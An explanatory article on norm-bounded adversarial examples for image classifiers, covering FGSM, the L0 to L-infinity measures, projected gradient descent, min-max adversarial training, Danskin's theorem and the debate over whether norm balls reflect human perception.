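# Norm-bounded adversarial examples: the projected gradient attack and what it assumes about human perception

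## Adversarial examples and how small changes are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that a model labels correctly. The model then gives it a different label, often with high confidence, although the photograph looks the same to a person. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for speech, text, malware and financial records. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still lists the problem as hard to mitigate, and describes a cycle in which researchers publish defences and stronger attacks then break them.

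Most of the research studies a restricted version of the problem, in which the attacker starts from a real input and may change it only slightly. A norm measures the size of the change, which must stay within a fixed budget, written ε. All the inputs within that budget make up the norm ball around the original. Since 2017 the usual way to search the ball has been projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves step by step toward inputs the model handles badly. This approach assumes that people would not notice a change within the ball and that the right answer stays the same. Both assumptions are empirical, and much of the dispute over norm-bounded attacks is about how far they hold.

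### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The list holds one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value runs from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are often written as fractions such as 8/255.

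The network computes a score for every possible label. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the output is, where θ is the network's parameters, x is the input and y is the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

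Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. The same computation also gives the gradient with respect to the input x, which has one slope for each pixel value. Each slope shows whether brightening or darkening that value raises the loss, and how steeply. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

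### From the discovery to a one-step attack

NIST traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to find adversarial examples by gradient-based optimisation. One of these groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, studied deep image networks and named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. In practice, they minimised a weighted sum of the squared length of the change and the loss toward the chosen label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. With changes that people could hardly see, they made a network label photographs of quite different things as ostriches. Random noise did far less damage, even when it was much stronger,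 so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including some with a different design or different training data.

That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

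Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss, and values that would leave the valid range are clipped to 0 or 1. On ImageNet photographs, a step equal to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the example, a panda that is classified as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with a much larger step of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

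### Four measures of a change

The change, δ = x′ − x, is a list with one entry per input value. Four measures of its size recur in the literature. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three that attacks on images use most: L0, L2 and L-infinity.

- L0 is the number of entries that are not zero. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves it the same. For colour images some researchers count pixels instead of values.
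- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ².
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A limit on it lets every value move at once, as long as none moves by more than ε.

The four measures can give very different sizes for the same change. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The common L-infinity budget for such an image is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the common L2 budget is 0.5.

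| Change to the image | L0 (values) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves by 0.009 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 1.74 is √3,072 × 8/255, the L2 length of the largest change that fits inside the L-infinity ball. It is about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. However, the L-infinity ball does not contain the whole L2 ball. Changing a single value by half its range exactly meets the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget. A model that resists one kind of change may therefore fail against the other, so a claim that a model is "robust at 0.5" can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

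### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change of 3% in each value could overturn a confident answer. A linear model shows how it can happen. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and decides by whether the total score is above or below zero. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L-infinity budget the best choice is to move every value by the full ε, with the sign that matches its weight (or the opposite sign, to push the score down). Every term then pulls the same way, and the shift is

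ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. No other change inside the ball does better.

Suppose a linear model for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. Changing one input value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.0003, which is negligible. Changing every value by that amount in the direction that lowers the score shifts it by 0.031 × 30.72, or about 0.96. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, this can lower a score of 0.5, a 62% probability, to −0.46, or 39%. Noise of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the shift is εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. They also tested FGSM on a logistic regression model trained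 to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM finds the true worst case for this kind of model, and with ε at 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead does best by changing each value in proportion to its weight. The largest shift in the score is then ε times the L2 norm of the weights, or about 0.28 in the same example with a budget of 0.5. If all the weight were on a single pixel value and the L2 norm stayed the same, the L2 attacker could still shift the score by 0.28, but the L-infinity attacker could shift it by less than 0.02. Which ball allows the larger shift therefore depends on the model as well as on the budget.

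It is less certain how much of this applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, and Carlini and Wagner thought in 2016 that this appeared to be true, but later measurements were evidence against it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow a different linear rule in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. The linear calculation still proves that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it is at best an incomplete explanation of why deep networks in particular fail.

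### Who attacks, and with what budget

FGSM needs the gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access, which means knowing the model's design and parameters and, in NIST's definition, its training data too. With black-box access, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. This is often enough, because an attacker can estimate gradients from repeated queries, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on some of them fooling the target as well. The threat model covers what the attacker knows, wants and may change, and the norm ball specifies only the last of these. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testing with white-box access, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

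Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which models commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, set the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and for ImageNet at 4/255 in L-infinity. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3 in L-infinity, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD standard. At that budget, one FGSM step cut the accuracy of the paper's ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The 99.2% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of test images it classifies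 correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where that one failed.

The MNIST budget is much larger than the others because the digits are nearly black and white. Each pixel records little more than whether there is ink, and people can easily read a digit through noise of that strength. The budget could not be raised much further. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

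Goodfellow and colleagues based the original argument for L-infinity on precision. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier's output should not change in response to differences smaller than that. This would justify a budget of about one step on the 255-step scale. The customary budgets are larger, at four steps on ImageNet, eight on CIFAR-10 and about 76 on MNIST, and must be justified some other way.

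### Small in norm, imperceptible and label-preserving

Existing defences tend to conflate three properties that a change can have. A change is small in norm if its computed size is small, which a computer can check. It is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the altered input from the original, which depends on who is looking, for how long, and whether they have the original beside it. It is label-preserving if both inputs have the same right answer, whether or not anyone can see the change. The right answer is usually taken to be the oracle label, which is the label that careful people would give.

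In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat indistinguishable and content-preserving changes as falling under different rules for the attacker. People must not be able to notice an indistinguishable change, while a content-preserving change can be obvious as long as, for example, a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person.

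For photographs, imperceptible changes almost always preserve the label, since people who cannot tell two pictures apart will label them the same way, except perhaps when they were already unsure of the label. But a change that preserves the label can be easy to see. Grey noise of strength 0.3 on an MNIST digit is obvious, yet a 7 is still recognizable as a 7. The norm of a change is not a reliable measure of whether people will notice it or whether it preserves the label. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the standard counterexample of turning or shifting a photograph slightly, which hardly anyone will notice even though nearly every pixel value changes and the norm is large. The same paper argues that a change of small norm can also alter what people see, for instance by removing a few important edges. Closeness in norm is therefore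 neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, a conclusion that *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) draws from several earlier studies.

Authors give different reasons for using the same norm ball. Mądry and colleagues say they choose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) refers to pictures that look identical to the human eye and, in the next sentence, to a very small norm, as if the two were equivalent. Croce and colleagues make the weaker claim that the true label should stay the same within the budget.

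A robust accuracy benchmark counts a model as right when it keeps its original answer everywhere in the ball, which assumes that the oracle label doesn't change there. If the label does change at some point, the benchmark counts the model's mistake there as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) calls such an input an invariance adversarial example. The score doesn't depend on whether a person could see the change. Visibility matters when an attacker has to get past a human observer, and that depends on the situation rather than the image.

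## The min-max formulation and the projected gradient attack

Many early defences targeted one known attack and left open how a model would perform against others. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead expressed the property a robust model should have as an optimisation problem, then asked whether standard methods could solve it. The problem nests an attack inside a training procedure, and they used PGD for the attack.

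### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss small:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs x and labels y from the distribution of real data. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input before the model receives it:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes to an input, usually the L-infinity ball of radius ε. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change that raises the loss on that input the most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer finds the parameters θ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. This average, ρ(θ), is the adversarial risk. Together, the two steps form a min-max, or saddle point, problem.

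Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can tailor the change to the finished model, as the online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains. The objective therefore assumes white-box access. The attacker also chooses a separate change for each input. On a finite training set, maximising each loss separately gives the same result as maximising them all jointly, since each change affects only one term of the average.

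A small adversarial risk guarantees that few inputs are vulnerable to any allowed attack, including attacks not yet invented. If a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An allowed attack can therefore succeed only on inputs where the largest loss in the ball is at least 0.69, and the share of such inputs is at most ρ(θ)/0.69. For example, a risk of 0.069 means robust accuracy is at least 90%. The guarantee holds only if the risk is computed from the true maximum loss for each input, which an attack may fail to find.

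Mądry and colleagues trace formulations of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. They also place their work within robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under every disturbance in a given set. Two groups had already posed versions of the min-max problem for neural networks in 2015, but with one-step attackers. In this framework, FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, by treating the loss as linear across the whole ball. Training on FGSM examples, a common defence at the time, uses that crude solution when solving the outer problem.

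### What the allowed set stands for

The objective does not require S to be a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues justify using the L-infinity ball only by their aim of capturing perceptual similarity and by earlier work that had studied it as a natural notion of an adversarial change. They call more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for future research. They assumed the link between the ball and perception and ran no experiment with human viewers to test it.

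Later lecture notes by members of the same group, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), are more explicit about this. They describe the choice of S as domain-specific and list alternatives to the norm ball. One allows any image that produces similar activations in a hidden layer of VGG, an image-recognition network. Others allow small rotations and shifts, or displace pixels instead of recolouring them. According to the notes, the set that really matters contains all images that a person thinks look reasonably the same as the original, and it is extremely hard to characterise.

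The ball is more practical than that set because a computer can check membership and find the nearest allowed point almost instantly. PGD depends on both operations. The drawback is that the guarantee covers only S and is desirable only if the right label stays the same throughout S.

### The attack step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small FGSM step and projects the result back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. Mądry and colleagues credit the iterated attack to earlier work. The attack increases the loss, and is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For an L-infinity budget, it runs as follows.

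1. Add an independent random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Project the result back into the ball around the original x, and clip it again to the range from 0 to 1.
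5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and clipping, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The formula printed in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at the original input x, while the lecture notes take it at the current point. If the gradient were always taken at x, every step would move each value in the same direction, and with enough steps the attack would end at the FGSM point. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can change direction where the loss surface curves inside the ball.

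As with the linear model, the best step depends on the norm. For L-infinity it uses the sign of the gradient, and for L2 it uses the gradient rescaled to length α. Under L1 the step would change only the value with the steepest slope. Mądry and colleagues also preferred the sign because it makes the step size easy to choose. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.3, so a pixel value could move up to 0.4 within an interval 0.6 wide. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2/255, so a value could move up to 14/255 within an interval 16/255 wide.

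The random start also helps during training. The tutorial chapter warns that if every attack began at the original input, a network could learn a loss surface that is nearly flat at those points and steep just beside them. The attack would then get a misleading gradient where it starts.

### Projecting onto the three balls

The projection returns the point of the ball that is nearest in Euclidean distance. How to compute it depends on the norm.

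For L-infinity, the projection clips each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. The limit on valid pixel values also applies to each entry separately, so the two clips can be combined into one that keeps xᵢ + δᵢ between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε).

For L2, if a change δ has Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ greater than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction. The projection leaves shorter changes as they are.

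For L1, the projection subtracts the same amount τ from the size of every entry and sets entries smaller than τ to zero. Let u₁, u₂, … be the sizes sorted from largest to smallest, and let k be the largest number for which uₖ is greater than (u₁ + … + uₖ − ε)/k. That fraction is τ. For example, suppose the change is (0.50, 0.30, 0.05) and the budget ε is 0.60. With k = 3 the fraction is about 0.083, which is more than 0.05, so the smallest entry becomes zero. With k = 2 it is 0.10, and the projected change is (0.40, 0.20, 0), whose sizes add up to 0.60. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a faster exact method in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, with an expected running time proportional to the number of entries.

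A two-pixel image illustrates the L-infinity attack. Let the original be (0.50, 0.98), with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel is positive throughout and the attack starts at the original.

| Round | After the step | After projection onto the ball | After clipping to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.52, 1.00) | (0.52, 1.00) | (0.52, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.54, 1.02) | (0.53, 1.01) | (0.53, 1.00) |

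Further rounds change nothing, because the first pixel has used its whole budget and the second has reached white. FGSM would have arrived at the same point in one step, because neither slope changed sign. If the slope for the first pixel had turned negative after round 1, PGD would have moved that pixel back to 0.50 in round 2, while FGSM would still have sent it to 0.53.

Suppose that an L2 attack with ε = 0.05 has reached the change (0.06, 0.08). Its length is √(0.0036 + 0.0064) = 0.10, twice ε, so the projection halves it to (0.03, 0.04). Adding this to the same picture gives (0.53, 1.02), and clipping lowers the second pixel to 1.00. The remaining change, (0.03, 0.02), has a length of only 0.036. The change nearest to (0.06, 0.08) that satisfies both limits is about (0.046, 0.02), which has the full length of 0.05. Projecting first and clipping afterwards keeps the change within both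 limits, but for norms other than L-infinity it can leave part of ε unused.

The waste is worst for L1. The usual L1 radius for CIFAR-10 is 12, according to *Mind the box* (2021). No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation with an L1 norm of 12 must change at least twelve values, and much of the L1 ball lies outside the set of valid images. *Mind the box* therefore defines the allowed set as the valid images within the ball, and projects directly onto that set.

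### How well PGD solves the inner problem

A deep network's loss is not a concave function of the input, so it can have many local maxima, and a method that only increases the loss may stop at a poor one. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, analysed an idealised version of the attack that takes infinitely small steps along the gradient. The loss never falls along its path. When the path reaches the boundary of an L-infinity ball, it slides along that face. But it can stop at a saddle point as well as at a local maximum, and the analysis does not guarantee that this maximum is the highest in the ball.

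Mądry and colleagues therefore examined the question experimentally by running PGD from many random starting points in the ball around the same image, on ordinary and on adversarially trained networks. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few rounds. When they used 100,000 starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The final losses were much smaller on the adversarially trained networks.

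The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two of these final points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the successful changes even pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction FGSM would never take. The ball thus appears to contain many separate maxima of nearly equal height, so an attacker does about equally well whichever one they find.

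From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss, will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a model that resists PGD would resist all other first-order attacks. They compared this with modern cryptography, where security is required only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist that gradient methods can't find. A defender who relies on the conjecture assumes that attackers can't find them by other means.

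The same researchers also tested the conjecture publicly. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017), they trained a network at the 0.3 budget, released it and ranked the attacks that others submitted. In November 2017, a 100-step PGD attack from one starting point left the network 92.52% accurate, and 50 restarts reduced this to 89.62%. The best later attack, submitted in August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. In almost four years, further attacks had succeeded on only about 160 more of the 10,000 test images. This is good support for the conjecture, but only for one network on an easy dataset. The effect of the restarts also shows that one run is not sufficient even when the losses are closely grouped, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image is classified correctly.

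Another weakness of PGD is that it usually maximises the cross-entropy, which only measures how little probability the correct label has, while the attacker wants a wrong label. Maximising the cross-entropy can therefore miss a misclassified point in the ball. Suppose that the ball contains one point where three labels have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another where they have 0.45, 0.55 and 0, with the correct label listed first. The cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the first, where the model is right, over the second, where it is wrong.

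Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. For each wrong label, their attack searches for the change that maximises that label's score minus the correct label's score, then keeps the change that gives the largest difference. Training still minimises cross-entropy, so the attack and the training no longer have exactly opposite objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The *MNIST challenge* results suggest that the correction matters, though not much for that network. A gradient attack on the difference in scores, with the target label chosen optimally, reduced accuracy to 88.85%, compared with 89.62% for an attack on cross-entropy with 50 restarts.

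### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

The trainer needs the gradient of the adversarial risk with respect to θ. The worst change to each input depends on θ, but Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the trainer can ignore this dependence when computing the gradient.

For one input, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its maximum over all δ in S. Suppose that S is compact, as a norm ball is, that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. As θ moves in a direction h, φ then changes at the rate

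φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*),

where δ* ranges over all the changes that attain the maximum. If only one change does so, the formula simplifies to ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*). The trainer can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss on the altered input as in ordinary training.

The rule holds for a linear model. Let the loss be −w·x, so a higher score w·x means a lower loss. The worst change in the L-infinity ball is δ* = −ε · sign(w), and the worst loss is −w·x + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Its gradient with respect to w is −x + ε · sign(w), which equals −(x + δ*), the ordinary gradient at the attacked input. If a weight is zero, however, every allowed change to the matching input value gives the same loss. The L1 norm has a kink there, so the worst loss has no gradient.

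Deep networks violate the conditions in several ways. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and return positive inputs unchanged, so the loss itself has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks make up a vanishing share of the space and that training will not land on them.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that each local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region of the ball, so the gradient still lowers the worst loss within that region. This result is weaker because the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack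 that falls well short of the maximum can give a misleading update, and notes that in practice people generally stop the attack early instead of looking for the optimum.

The third gap was an error in the 2017 paper. A corollary in its appendix states that, even when there are several maximisers, a step against the gradient of the loss at any one of them lowers φ, provided that gradient is not zero. The proof correctly shows that φ rises in the direction of the gradient, and concludes from this that φ must fall in the opposite direction. That holds for a smooth function, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

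*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample with a single parameter. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains this maximum, including δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. According to the corollary, a step in the direction −1 should lower φ, but φ is already at its minimum, and a step of any size raises it.

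Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can have the same effect when steps have a finite size. At θ = 0.01 the maximiser is unique and the gradient is correct, but a step of 0.1 moves θ to −0.09 and raises φ from 0.01 to 0.09. Real networks seem to have many near-ties. According to Cevher's slides, PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate changes to the input with similar losses, much as Mądry and colleagues had found. Having many maxima of similar height makes the attacker's problem easy, but it also makes the gradient less reliable for training.

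The practical consequences are less clear. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative update from a correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But standard PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard method is mainly that it works in practice, as Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

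### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems.

1. Draw a small batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Hold θ fixed and run PGD on each input from a new random start.
3. Replace each input with its attacked version and keep the original label.
4. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ on the attacked inputs, treating the changes as constants.
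5. Take one step that lowers this loss, and go back to step 1.

Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up. Even with one start, an update with seven PGD steps takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training, and an update with 40 steps takes 41. Some practitioners also mix in the loss on the unaltered inputs, which slightly improves clean accuracy, according to the tutorial chapter.

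That chapter demonstrates the loop on a small MNIST network with ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, PGD caused errors on about 71% of the test images. After adversarial training, it caused errors on 2.8%, and doubling the number of attack steps raised this only to 2.9%. PGD can fail simply because a network's gradients are uninformative, so the chapter also plots the loss around a test digit. For the ordinary network, the loss rose steeply along the attack direction. For the adversarially trained network, it was nearly flat in both that direction and a random one. The plot covers only two directions, but it suggests that the attack failed because there were few adversarial examples to find.

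Training on attacks that need less compute than PGD can fail badly. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples at the full budget of 8/255. The network correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images, 95.1% of FGSM-attacked ones and 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. FGSM generates such a narrow range of examples that the network had learned to recognise them, an effect known as label leaking. The problem lessens with smaller budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD.

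### Why robust models need more capacity

It is harder to keep whole balls on the right side of a decision boundary than single points. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the squares around them, so separating the squares requires a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a small convolutional network whose two layers had two and four filters. (A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network slides across the image.) They then repeatedly doubled the network's size. Under PGD training, the smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As size increased, the loss on attacked examples fell.

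One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a standard residual network, a common design for image recognition, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. After PGD training, the wider network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 79.4% for the standard one. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD improved much less, from 43.7% to 45.8%. After ordinary training, the wider network reached 95.2% on clean images but only 3.5% under attack. In this experiment, PGD training made the wider network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points, a loss that the extra width did not prevent.

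### The original results

Mądry and colleagues attacked their final networks with PGD, using both the cross-entropy and a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label. They also tried black-box attacks, which applied changes computed on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
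| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings (40 and 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss (40 and 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD transferred from a copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" described the MNIST network as very robust and the CIFAR-10 result as "still far from satisfactory", though RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 entry has since reached 73.71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation limit. Both of the paper's robust accuracy figures are upper bounds, and the attack on CIFAR-10 used no restarts.

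The MNIST network was small enough for the authors to inspect what it had learned. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just rescales the image, and together with the ReLU that follows, it outputs zero for every pixel darker than some threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could brighten a black background pixel to 0.3, and the next layer would still receive zero. The attacker could darken a fully white pixel in the digit only to 0.7, which is still above the threshold.

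This solution suits MNIST's digits unusually well because they are nearly black and white, so few pixels lie near a threshold. Photographs have no such gap between ink and background, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two datasets. The protection also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's budget exceeded 0.3.

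The adversarially trained networks also had very unequal biases in the output layer, where a bias is a fixed amount added to a digit's score regardless of the image. The authors suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the networks had learned to predict them less readily. They then tried to build the thresholds and the other features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every image in the test set.

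## The case for the norm ball as a first requirement

Researchers who defend the norm ball do not claim that real attackers stay within it. Carlini and colleagues, whose guide to testing defences makes the fullest case for it, call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, describe resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, as do Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Harder tests are worth running only on a model that has this resistance, but having it proves little about how the model would do on them.

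### Why a failure inside the ball matters

Suppose an attacker can make every change in the norm ball S, and other changes too, which together form a larger set T. The highest loss in T is at least as high as the highest loss in S, so a model that fails somewhere in S also fails somewhere in T. But a model can withstand every change in S and still fail elsewhere in T. For example, someone who wants to get a banned picture past a content filter can crop it, rotate it, write over it or slightly change every pixel value. If the slight pixel changes are enough to defeat the filter, the attacker can get the picture through without using the other methods.

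Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails inside the ball will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models. They need the "almost" because the argument assumes that the attacker can make any change within the ball, and someone who can only put stickers on a road sign can't. The argument also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball.

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying defences. One is to stop real attackers. Another is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attack searches for it directly. If a thorough search finds nothing, random disturbances of the same size are unlikely to do harm. The third reason is to compare models with people. Some models classify images more accurately than people do, yet small changes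 to the images can make the models no more accurate than guessing, which suggests that they classify in a fundamentally different way. For the last two purposes, it doesn't matter whether a real attacker would stay within the budget.

### A rule that lets others refute a claim

A scientific claim has to be refutable, and Carlini and colleagues argue that claims of robustness often can't be refuted unless they specify a threat model. The claim that a model resists adversarial examples is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. By contrast, a single image can refute the claim that a model keeps its answer under any change of up to 8/255, and anyone can check that image by measuring the change and running the model.

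The rule also applies to attackers. If a defence claims to resist changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count a larger change as a break, even if it is small in another norm. Some claims can be ruled out by arithmetic. The median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so no model can be robust beyond that distance on most of the test set.

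Two attacks can obey the same norm bound and still produce very different-looking images, because the bound limits the size of a change but not its shape. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat studied attacks with a fixed L1 budget, which tend to make large changes to a few values. They capped the change to any one value at 32/255 or less. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80%.

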